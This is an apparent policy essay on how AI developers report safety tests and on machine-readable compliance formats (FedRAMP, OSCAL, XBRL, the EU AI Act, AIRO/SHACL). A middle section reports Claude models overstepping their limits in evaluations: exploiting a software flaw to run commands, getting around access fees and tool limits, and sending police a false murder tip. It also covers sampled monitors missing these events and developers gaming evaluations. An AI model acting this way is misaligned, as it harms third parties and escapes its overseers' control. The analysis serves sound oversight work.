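For tests of dangerous abilities, developers have the opposite incentive. A developer looks safer if it files the lowest score from ten attempts to make a model plan a cyberattack, but the highest score is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. The regulator therefore needs the results of all the runs, because a rule to file the average would be wrong for some tests.

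### Registered plans, numbered runs and computing records

Researchers in medicine and psychology have dealt with selective reporting through preregistration, which means publishing their plan before they collect the data. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. For the refusal test, the plan would specify the model version, the 100 requests, the grading rules, the number of runs and the pass mark.

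The grading rules matter as much as the number of runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. An engineer can therefore get a better result without rerunning the test, by trying three graders on the same answers and keeping the most lenient. The same paper calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

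Several recent proposals would change this. The reporting schema of Reuel and colleagues has an entry for a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan that predates the evaluation and sets out how tasks will be chosen or excluded. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) would have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried, and treat unregistered results as exploratory. *Reproducibility* (2025) favours making preregistration compulsory for AI research, though it cites evidence from other fields that the practice can cause stress and lengthen projects. Longer projects would be a particular problem for a developer that releases a model every ten weeks.

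A regulator would want the timestamp on a plan to be older than the first test run, and the developer's word is not enough to establish that. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, is a good example of the practice in most respects, with a public protocol and a list of departures from it. However, it states that the protocol's timestamp precedes the posting of the manuscript, which proves only that the plan is older than the publication.

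Preregistration is robust against secret rehearsals when runs differ only by luck. After ten private runs, the one registered run still has a 6% chance of passing. But rehearsals can help a developer find out which prompt or grader produces a flattering score and then register that one.

Numbering test runs would expose many unreported practice runs. Tax inspectors like consecutively numbered invoices because a missing number is obvious. Testing software could similarly take the next number from an append-only log before each run starts, so that an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result. Developers sometimes have good reasons to abandon a run, such as a crash or a broken grader, and would record them in the log. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues similarly recommend publishing every submitted score permanently and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time.

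An engineer can still run the test outside the numbered system. The last remedy is to compare the numbered runs with a resource the engineer can't avoid using, which for training is computing power. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An auditor who knows how many chips the company has and what each did that quarter would notice if a run of this size were missing from the record. Finding such undisclosed runs is one purpose of the third AI Assurance Level.

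A test of 100 requests might occupy one server for a few minutes, too little to show up in rounded totals of computing use, so the auditor would do better to count requests. The system that runs the model can log each request. If a developer ran the test ten times and reported one run, the log would contain about 1,000 entries, compared with the 100 requests reported. This works if the auditor can see the log of every system that runs the model, including an engineer's own test machine. Anthropic regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive and shares evidence with outside evaluators instead of publishing it, so the public could not make this comparison.

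### Anthropic's unnoticed logs

A developer may keep complete and accurate logs without knowing what is in them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

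On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set up an automated process in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and alerted the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

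The police had a record of the tip as well. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Both organisations had held a record of the event for more than two months without noticing what it was.

Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false lead in a murder case, but an automatic check of the run against its instructions might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank. A record of the run could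 have been true, complete and arguably compliant despite the false lead.

The sources differ even on when the police learned of it. The police give 7 October, while a note at the end of Anthropic's report gives 8 October, the day the two sides met. Both may be right if one date refers to the first message and the other to the full account, so a `date_notified` field would need a definition.

The false tip was not an isolated delay.

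| Event | Date | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three break-ins reported in July | April 2026 | July 2026 | OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| False homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | An internal review |

In the first two cases, something outside the company's routine monitoring prompted the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, apart from some high-risk evaluations, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Samples can easily miss rare events. In the July search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, according to Anthropic's figures quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A random 1% sample of those runs would have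 had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

Even a larger search can miss incidents outside its scope. In August, Anthropic scanned recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for escapes from their test environments. There was little reason to expect that scan to find the police tip, because Haiku 4.5 had already been released and filling in a form is not an escape.

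Human and automatic reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In its tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the earlier break-ins. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that everything was simulated.

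Anthropic published these failures itself and has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Other developers may have similar gaps they haven't looked for. A regulator therefore needs more than proof that logs exist. Useful figures would include the share of planted test cases that a monitor catches, the share of transcripts that a person or an automated system reviewed, and the time between an event and its discovery. The regulator would also need to know what the reviewer was looking for.

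### Gamed measures, penalties and whistleblowers

Once regulators rely on such figures, developers will have a reason to improve them without improving safety. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could likewise train a model on requests resembling the 100 in the refusal test. The model would pass on the first numbered, attested run, and the record would be accurate, but the model might still help an attacker who phrased requests differently.

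Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The laboratory readings were accurate, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Hidden and changing tests can similarly help reveal whether an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Keeping the questions secret conflicts somewhat with preregistration, but a developer can get around this by publishing a hash of the questions in advance and the questions themselves later.

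Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion, and American courts sent two employees to prison. Penalties like these are the main reply to the objection that any measure can be gamed, because the law can punish a misleading record that passes every technical check. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. "Incomplete" should cover the nine unreported runs if the Commission asked for all of them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to change many decisions by itself because it is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the law's stricter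 duties.

A fine deters a developer only if it expects to be found out, and the people most likely to know about the other nine runs are the engineers who ran them. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. It protects employees who use such channels if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who only maintains the testing software.

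Whistleblowers also need specific records to cite. If an engineer remembers only that "we ran it a lot that week", an investigator has little to check, and the company can reply that the other runs were trials of the software. If the developer had to number its runs and keep its request logs, the engineer could identify the day and the machine. The investigator could then demand those entries and compare them with the single result the company signed.

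## Whether companies and regulators will use a common format

Numbered test runs and request logs help an investigator only if developers keep them and the regulator has software that can read them. Advocates of RegTech expect a regulator to help design digital reporting and then use it, while advocates of automatic evidence expect developers to adopt a format because it saves them work. Outside auditors need a common format least, because when they work inside the company they can read whatever files they find, though slowly.

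Frontier developers don't yet report on safety in a common data format, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The closest case is FedRAMP, the US government programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. It helped create OSCAL, the family of formats that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues extended to AI.

### Why cloud companies did not use OSCAL

Under FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, a cloud company writes a security plan that explains in prose how it meets each control on a long list. An outside assessor tests the controls, and officials read the results. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP called these plans at best a minor improvement on a template from 1998 and complained that their text has no direct link to the system it describes.

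Officials have worried about compliance paperwork for decades. When NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans in 1990, it could not tell whether the agencies used the plans for planning or whether the plans were "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

FedRAMP dates the start of work on OSCAL to 2016. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a set of slides from a non-profit that supports the format, dates it to 2018. The first full version of OSCAL came out in 2021, and FedRAMP received its first submissions in the format a year later. Yet none of the more than 100 Rev5 authorisations that FedRAMP processed in 2025 used OSCAL.

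The format itself was part of the reason. In feedback to the OSCAL Foundation, people called OSCAL technically viable but too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous. Two companies could describe the same safeguard differently and both produce valid files.

The checking software didn't help much. According to a March presentation by FedRAMP (2024), one of its two validation tools produced many false positives and was complex to run. The other was easier to integrate but did not cover FedRAMP's own requirements, so a company could pass the tool's checks and still not know whether its package was complete.

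Companies also got little in return. In May 2024, someone asked FedRAMP (2024) how much time OSCAL would save if OSCAL packages waited in the same queue as the others. FedRAMP had no figures yet and said it planned to collect some in pilots. A company that had already paid for a plan in Word would have had to pay again to convert it, without knowing whether it would get an answer sooner.

Agencies had no reason to buy software for files that nobody sent. A 2024 White House memo tried to fix the government's side of this problem. As reproduced in FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section V. Automation and Efficiency*, it states that FedRAMP should receive all its material as machine-readable data through APIs "to the extent feasible", that PDF and Word files don't count as machine-readable, and that agencies must use OSCAL. Because these duties fell on government bodies, the companies that had to produce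 the data were free to carry on as before, and did so in 2025.

### The January 2026 proposal

On 13 January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) released six proposals, including one to make machine-readable packages compulsory on the Rev5 route. New applicants would have had to comply from 30 September 2026, with no grace period. Companies already in the programme would have had to convert their packages at their next annual assessment after that date. Any that had not converted by 30 September 2027 would have lost their authorisation and had to start again.

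FedRAMP also offered rewards for machine-readable packages. It would review these packages first and list the companies that supplied them higher in its online marketplace. Its target for reviewing all other packages would rise from 30 days to 90.

Under the proposal, FedRAMP would have accepted OSCAL, as well as any other public format that at least five certified companies agreed to use and maintain. It would have dropped any format that no company adopted within a year. FedRAMP saw no need for a single universal format because computers have converted data between formats for 50 years.

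The argument that software can convert between formats is more convincing for cloud security than for AI. Every company in FedRAMP's Rev5 process reports on controls from the same NIST catalogue, in which AC-02 always means account management, so a program can match entries in different files by control number. The AI Act has no such catalogue. A program could convert one developer's entry for "severe cyber risk" into another's format, but no one would know whether the two companies meant the same thing by the term.

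The proposal also defined "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and gives a factual, reproducible observation of the system. For example, a program might query a company's storage and report that 412 of 412 disks are encrypted. According to FedRAMP, the output of generative AI does "not constitute a factual record of the system state", and companies must not use it to generate telemetry. A chatbot's statement that all the disks are encrypted would not count, even if true, because it is not an observation of the disks.

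Under this rule, a company could still have submitted AI-written compliance documents, such as a chatbot's description of its security, provided it did not present them as telemetry. The proposal recommended that companies replace prose with telemetry where feasible, but did not require it.

A regulator of frontier models could borrow the distinction with some adjustment. A transcript is a factual record of what a model answered, but it isn't fully reproducible, because the model may answer the same question differently next time. If a second model graded the answer, the score is a probabilistic inference. A test log could therefore contain both a factual transcript and a score that doesn't count as telemetry under FedRAMP's definition. Anthropic's search for break-ins likewise produced a factual count of transcripts scanned and a count of incidents that depends partly on the judgement of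 Claude, which reviewed the transcripts.

### What the companies' objections changed

FedRAMP closed the consultation on 11 March and announced the outcome two weeks later. *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) acknowledged that a significant majority of comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of the change after years of investment in a manual process. Nearly all commenters wanted more time.

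FedRAMP made concessions on both scope and dates. It now sorts certifications, formerly called authorisations, into four classes, from A (entry level) to D (the most sensitive data). Only Class D companies would have to supply comprehensive machine-readable data. Companies in the other classes would supply some machine-readable data and most of the rest as semi-structured text. Class D companies would update their packages for significant changes twice a year, instead of by the end of the month after each change.

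FedRAMP also declined to build the missing tools. It estimated that building them would take several years and require three to five times its budget or more, and it expected the result to be poor. It left the job to industry and to non-profits such as the OSCAL Foundation.

The final version, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, came out in June and took effect on 4 July. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, simplified JSON documents replace Word and Excel templates, with OSCAL as an option in some cases. After about ten years, OSCAL, which FedRAMP helped to invent, had become optional for companies, although FedRAMP (2026) still requires agencies' tools to read and write it.

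| | January proposal | March announcement | June rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Rev5 applications | Full machine-readable package from 30 September 2026 | Class D: full data from 1 May 2027; other classes: mostly structured text from 1 January 2027 | Classes B to D: JSON record from 1 January 2027 |
| Existing Rev5 services | Next annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Next annual assessment from 1 November 2027 | From 1 August 2027, with grace until the next independent assessment |
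| Format | OSCAL or another approved public format | Details to follow; Word and Excel retired | FedRAMP's own light JSON schemas; OSCAL optional in some cases |
| Final sanction | Loss of authorisation after 30 September 2027 | Corrective action, applied quarterly | Loss of certification, by 1 February 2028 at the latest |

The June rules are lighter than the January proposal, but they require more of some companies than the March announcement did. A new Class D applicant must have the JSON record four months before the date FedRAMP had announced for machine-readable data, although FedRAMP had promised not to move any of its dates earlier. Companies may have minded the earlier date less because the record is much simpler. FedRAMP will also stop accepting new applications through the older Rev5 route after 11 June 2027.

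FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) describes the document that replaces the old security plan. For each rule, the company explains how it follows the rule, or why it doesn't and what risk this creates for customers. It also includes its own checks, an independent assessor's checks and any reply to the assessor's comments. The company supplies all of this in both JSON and a human-readable form. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with the argument behind it, and a similar record for frontier models would have had room for METR's reasons.

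Much of this record is still prose inside JSON fields. Software can confirm that an explanation exists and that an assessor has commented on it, but a person has to read both. FedRAMP's schemas set only a minimum structure, and companies may add to it. The rules make the company responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the whole package, even when a consultant or software tool supplied the information (FedRAMP, 2026). The company is therefore still responsible for errors in a valid file.

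FedRAMP also publishes its own rules in machine-readable form. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), only this version is authoritative, and the web pages are for reference. Compliance tools can load the official rules directly, which should leave less room for each vendor to write its own version. Ryan and colleagues found that weakness in GDPR software. Vendors still have to interpret the rules.

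### The 20x route

FedRAMP announced a second route, called 20x, in March 2025. For 20x, it started with questions that a computer might be able to answer instead of trying to convert old documents.

The first draft of these questions, which FedRAMP published in April 2025, covers security measures such as encrypting all network traffic and requiring logins that resist phishing. Software can often answer them true or false by checking the system's settings. Every package had to be machine-readable, and the company had to be able to regenerate it on demand, so an official who doubted last month's file could ask for a new one.

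Some of the requirements fit this approach badly. One was to have "a dedicated staff and budget for security", which a company can meet with one employee, even if that is too few for the work. Another was to regularly review logs, but Anthropic's experience shows that the usefulness of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer looks for.

In the first pilot, 12 of 26 submissions led to an authorisation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The formal participants could choose a format for their machine-readable material, and none used OSCAL, the official standard. So companies were willing to produce structured data when the programme required it and they wanted what it offered, but not necessarily in a common format.

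The pilot also selected simple cases. Applicants had to run on a cloud platform that FedRAMP had already authorised, use mostly that platform's own services, and have recently passed another security audit or received a federal approval. Much of the data already existed in the platform's control systems. A company running its own 20-year-old servers would have found it much harder to take part.

FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers with the June rules (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by 3 November FedRAMP had issued seven Class A certifications and its first full Class C certification, to the AI search company Perplexity. About 26 other products held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 had begun the process. This is respectable for a new route, but more than 500 services hold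 certifications through the old one.

Several of the products come from frontier developers. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot Class B certification, and Will lists Anthropic among the companies in the queue. Under the final rules, a Class C company on this route has to supply daily measurements for each security indicator, including up to a year of past measurements if it has them. Frontier developers can therefore hardly argue that they are unable to produce machine-readable compliance records. But these records cover the security of a cloud service, so even a perfect set wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

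A Class C applicant still needs an independent assessment from the previous three months, and must itself have checked its package within the previous seven days. Every quarter, certified companies must list the incidents they have reported or attest that none occurred. If an unreported incident turns up later, a regulator can take enforcement action over the attestation.

It is too early to tell whether agencies make better decisions with the new data. FedRAMP believes the pilot products have been widely used across government, but admits it lacks the data to show this properly. In October it also clarified how companies must publish their public JSON files, because a web application on another site can't read a file, even one that matches the schema, if the company's server blocks the request.

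### What compulsory XBRL achieved

Finance has a longer record with common formats. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) attaches a tag to each figure in a financial report, so software can tell revenue from profit without parsing the surrounding text. The results have depended a lot on how regulators introduced it.

In 2005, American bank regulators moved the quarterly reports of more than 8,000 banks to XBRL. They gave makers of banking software their own formulas for checking the reports. Before filing, a bank could see whether its figures added up, and it had to correct or explain any that didn't. In 2006 the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, reported that 95% of original filings met its requirements, up from 66% under the old system. Each analyst could handle 550 to 600 banks instead of 450 to 500. The regulators were reporting on their own project, but the figures are plausible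 because the banks were already filing the same numbers in the same boxes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a harder task with listed companies, whose accounts differ much more. Few companies joined its voluntary XBRL programme, which began in 2005. In 2009 the SEC made the format compulsory, first for about 500 of the largest companies and by 2011 for the rest. Adoption was then no longer a problem. Anyone can now download figures from thousands of companies and compare them without retyping.

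*Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first tagged filings from about 400 large companies and found errors in a quarter of them. Many were sign errors, such as a cost entered as a negative number under a tag that already treated it as an amount to subtract. The tagged data could therefore be wrong even when the printed accounts were correct. The SEC did not require auditors to check the tagged data, and in the early years it limited companies' liability for honest mistakes. This made the change easier to accept but gave companies less reason to be careful.

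Custom tags caused a different problem. A company that can't find a standard tag for an item may create its own. Some custom tags are necessary, because a film studio and an oil company have different things to report. But in *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues found that 40% of the custom tags they studied were unnecessary, because the standard list already had a tag with the same meaning. Software that searches for the standard tag misses these figures, even though every filing is valid.

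A Columbia University study (Harris and Morsfield, 2012) found that few investors used the data, partly because they didn't trust it. A law can make companies file data without making anyone use it, and errors last longer when nobody relies on the numbers. European rules for annual reports later reduced the problem of custom tags by requiring companies to link most of them to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning.

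Frontier developers would need custom fields even more than listed companies do, because they keep finding new risks and inventing new tests. But a developer could also use a custom field to avoid comparison. If it had an unfavorable result to report in the standard field for cyberattack tests, it could report a slightly different test in a custom field instead.

### The UK's attempt to turn rules into code

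In a more ambitious test in late 2017, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England brought banks and technology firms together for two weeks and showed that a computer could carry out a reporting rule written as code. In principle, the regulator could change the rule, and every bank's system would calculate the new figure without anyone rereading the rulebook. The potential savings looked large, since the Bank of England later estimated that regulatory reporting cost UK banks £2 billion to £4.5 billion a year.

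The regulators then ran pilots with several large banks in 2018 and 2019, which ended without a live system. A rule written as code can run only on data that uses the names and definitions it was written for, and these differ between banks even for ordinary products such as mortgages. Each bank would first have had to translate its data into a common model, which was much of the work that the code was meant to save.

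The regulators moved on to a slower joint programme, Transforming Data Collection, which prioritised common definitions and the redesign of individual reports. Ryan's first success factor, data governance, would suggest roughly this order. Developers of frontier models would face the same translation problem, and it would be harder for them because some of the terms have no settled meaning.

### What the AI Office can receive

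Developers send their documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure platform for exchanging files. EU SEND delivers a confidential Model Report to the right officials, but they still have to open and read it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out procedures in July 2026 for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Its annex sets format rules only for the written observations in which a company answers the Commission's preliminary findings against it. These must use A4 pages, a common font such as Times New Roman and margins of at least 2.5 cm, with at most 4,700 characters a page and at most 50 pages. Supporting evidence does not count towards the page limit. Courts have similar rules for legal arguments, which are meant for people to read.

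Article 14 of the regulation makes digital transmission the norm and requires a qualified electronic signature, the most strictly regulated kind in EU law. A document doesn't count as received if it is unusable, contains a virus or has a signature that the Commission can't verify. These checks show whether the file opens and who signed it but, unlike the US bank regulators' checks, not whether the numbers add up.

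Article 14(4) provides for companies to share information through APIs in real time or close to it. The Commission defines the method and duration, and may first invite the company to propose alternatives. It could use this access to follow a filter's settings or a monitor's alerts during an investigation. But the article does not define "safeguard failure" or specify which fields describe one, so the Commission would have to agree on the definition and fields with each company or impose them case by case.

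Article 2 may matter more, because it lets the Commission examine the model as well as the records. For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during interactions with the model. This may include everything the developer's own employees can access. Most outside evaluators have had less access, and the developer can't block the Commission's findings by withdrawing an invitation.

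The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access, to keep the evaluation confidential. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the developer's request logs. An auditor who later compares those logs with the reported test runs would need to know that the Commission caused the gap, and a dishonest developer might use the requirement to explain away other missing entries.

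### The first information requests and the staff to read the answers

In August 2026, the first month it could enforce these rules, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Officials can read the answers without special software, but comparing them is harder. If one company reports its safety tests by model, another by type of risk and a third by date, someone has to build a common table by hand and rebuild it when the companies update their answers.

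The AI Office has limited staff for this work. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The office also promotes AI research and coordinates policy, so only some of these people supervise frontier models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but it must consider whether they had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked with the developers, so this requirement could rule out some of the best candidates.

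The first big test of a common format may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the AI Act.

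If the investigations go ahead, most of the evidence will be in logs and transcripts that the companies hold in their own formats. The Commission could ask for all of them, but Anthropic alone has hundreds of millions of transcripts. Without a shared format and software to search them, the Commission would depend on the companies to tell it which ones matter. Under the regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court, so a log from 2026 may still have to be readable in 2036.

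### The conditions for adoption

Companies adopted a common format when they had to, or when it got them something they wanted. OSCAL was voluntary on a route where it brought no clear advantage, and by 2025 nobody used it. The SEC's voluntary programme attracted few companies until the SEC made XBRL compulsory. The 20x route is also voluntary, but it leads to federal customers, and companies put nearly 100 products in the queue within months. The AI Office has less to offer, since frontier developers don't need its approval before a release. It could still promise faster answers or fewer follow-up questions to developers that file structured data. It could also ask for answers in a set format when it uses its power to request information.

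Requiring companies to send machine-readable data worked best when the regulator could already use it. The bank regulators had tested their formulas and shared them with software makers before the first filing. The White House, however, told agencies to accept OSCAL before companies had any reason to send it. FedRAMP proposed to require machine-readable packages from companies while many agencies still needed Word documents. Using the data is also the best way to find mistakes in it, so when a regulator can't process the data it demands, the mistakes go unnoticed.

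Simple formats did better than complete ones. After a detailed schema failed, FedRAMP settled on a simple one that companies could extend. A simple schema leaves more of the meaning in free text and custom fields, where XBRL had problems. It still seems right for a first version, provided that someone regularly turns the most common custom fields into standard ones.

The companies that objected most to FedRAMP's January proposal had spent years on Word documents, while newcomers on the 20x route had little to convert. Frontier developers are more like the newcomers, because the Code of Practice dates from 2025 and they have written only a few Model Reports each. In five years they will have templates, consultants and internal software built around their own layouts, and will probably ask for more time, as the cloud companies did.

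The few frontier developers could agree on a format within months, and FedRAMP's proposal would have recognised a format backed by only five companies. But a common format would save a regulator less with so few developers than with 8,000 banks, and the largest developers could shape the fields around the tests they already do well on. A regulator would gain most from comparing a developer's new report with its previous one, which may be only weeks old when the next model is released.

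In all the successful cases, participants had agreed on most definitions first. Banks already knew what counted as a deposit, and cloud companies had NIST's numbered controls. The British pilots had trouble defining mortgages, even though the term is centuries old. For frontier models, developers and regulators would have to agree on what counts as a test run, a model version or a safeguard before a deadline could produce comparable data.

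## What an interoperability standard would have to specify

To check whether a developer retested a model after changing its safety filters, an official's software has to find the right version of the model, recognise what the developer calls a filter, and locate the test date in the file. It also needs a way to fetch the file, permission to read it, and a rule that connects the answer to a legal duty. The software may have to read a record written years earlier in an old edition of the format.

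A standard can deal with these problems in seven layers: identifiers, vocabulary, schemas, legal mappings, transport, access rules and versioning. Different organisations could maintain different layers. Other fields already have something usable for most layers, but nobody appears to have put them together for frontier models.

### Identifiers for models, versions and tests

An identifier for a deployed version would have to cover the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the tools the model can use, because a hash of the weights alone would be the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If any of these components changed, the identifier would change too, and software could flag every test result that refers to the old identifier. A developer may edit a system prompt several times a week, so the standard would also need a rule for which changes require a new test.

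Each test should have an identifier that covers the questions, the grading program and the version of each, because changes in software can affect results. Two models swapped places on the Virology Capabilities Test when Anthropic updated its testing software.

No public register seems to assign identifiers like these to frontier models. Finance closed a similar gap after the 2008 crisis with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies that take part in financial transactions. A non-profit foundation supervises the organisations that issue the codes. A similar foundation could run a register of models. The AI Office could also run it, since it already receives a list of versions in each Model Report. Part of the register would have to stay confidential, because developers use some models internally for weeks before announcing them.

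### The Data Privacy Vocabulary, AIRO and VAIR

The best-developed candidate for the vocabulary layer is the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which Ryan and colleagues had planned to use for their prototype. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, maintains it. The group at first worked mainly on the GDPR, but Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* how they persuaded the group to add AI.

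They had built two vocabularies of their own. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is the small core, with 56 classes, such as "AI system" and "risk", and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes, 44 sources of risk and 20 risk controls. DPV now has new modules for AI and for the AI Act, and larger ones for technology and risk, so one vocabulary can describe a company's duties under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

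A description in AIRO consists of linked statements, each with a subject, a relation and a value. Golpayegani and colleagues invented an example product, Proctify, which watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. These are some of the statements about it.

| Relation | Value | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| `airo:isAppliedWithinDomain` | `vair:Education` | A school or university uses it |
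| `airo:hasPurpose` | `vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest` | It looks for cheating |
| `airo:hasAISubject` | `vair:Student` | It affects students |
| `airo:hasAIUser` | `ex:instructor` | Instructors operate it |
| `airo:hasRisk` | `ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin` | It may make more mistakes with darker skin |
| `airo:hasRiskControl` | `ex:bias_testing` | The company tests for bias |

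Each prefix stands for a web address, so `vair:Student` means the same thing in every file, and anyone can look up its definition. Two companies can merge their files without first agreeing on a layout, because statements about the same thing share an address.

Terms that start with `ex:` are the company's own. Software outside the company can detect that Proctify has a risk, but it can't identify what kind unless the company adds a statement linking its term to a VAIR category. Without that link, a regulator who searched for systems with this kind of risk would miss Proctify. Custom tags caused the same problem in XBRL.

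Each shared term also needs a single definition, and existing definitions of risk differ. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The ISO vocabulary for risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good. AIRO adopts a third definition, limited to harms. A company that exported its ISO risk register without checking it could therefore send a regulator a list that includes business opportunities.

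### How a SHACL rule flags a high-risk system

SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) is a W3C standard for checking whether linked statements follow given rules. Golpayegani and colleagues have used it to detect systems that the AI Act prohibits or lists as high-risk. Their test for the high-risk list depends on five concepts: the system's domain, its purpose, its capability, who uses it, and whom it affects.

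SHACL reports data that break a rule. To detect high-risk systems, a programmer can write a rule that forbids a high-risk combination, so that any system with that combination sets off a message. A simplified rule for exam monitoring might look like this:

```
ex:ExamMonitoringRule
  a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass airo:AISystem ;
  sh:not [ sh:and (
    [ sh:path airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ;
      sh:hasValue vair:Education ]
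    [ sh:path airo:hasPurpose ;
      sh:hasValue vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest ]
  ) ] ;
  sh:message "High-risk: Annex III, point 3(d)" .
```

The checking program goes through every item labelled as an AI system. Proctify has both values, so the program prints the message. The message means that Proctify's provider probably has to meet the high-risk duties, not that Proctify has broken the law. A lawyer would still have to check the exceptions in Article 6 of the Act.

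The rule works only if the company enters the right purpose. The full description of Proctify also lists two others, "facial behaviour analysis" and "video analysis". If the company had entered only those two, every statement would have been true, but the rule would not have triggered. A second rule could require a value for each of the five concepts, but "video analysis" would satisfy that rule too.

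### How a SPARQL query produces documentation

SPARQL is W3C's query language for linked statements. Golpayegani and colleagues have written queries that generate risk management documents and the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires. A minimal query for the risk section could be:

```
SELECT ?risk ?control
WHERE {
  ex:proctify airo:hasRisk ?risk ;
              airo:hasRiskControl ?control .
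}
```

The program fills in the words with question marks, which are blanks. Here it returns one row, with the skin-colour risk and the bias testing, and a template can turn that row into a line of the document. When the company adds a risk, the next document includes it without anyone having to update the text.

Small choices in a query can make the document wrong. If Proctify had two risks and two controls, this query would return all four pairings, including controls unrelated to the risk beside them. To prevent this, the company would have to link each control to the risk it addresses, and the query would have to use that link. If Proctify had no controls, the query would return nothing, so the document would omit the risk. SPARQL's `OPTIONAL` keyword can prevent this, but the query writer has to include it. A standard should therefore include tested queries as well as terms.

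### Tests of the vocabulary in practice

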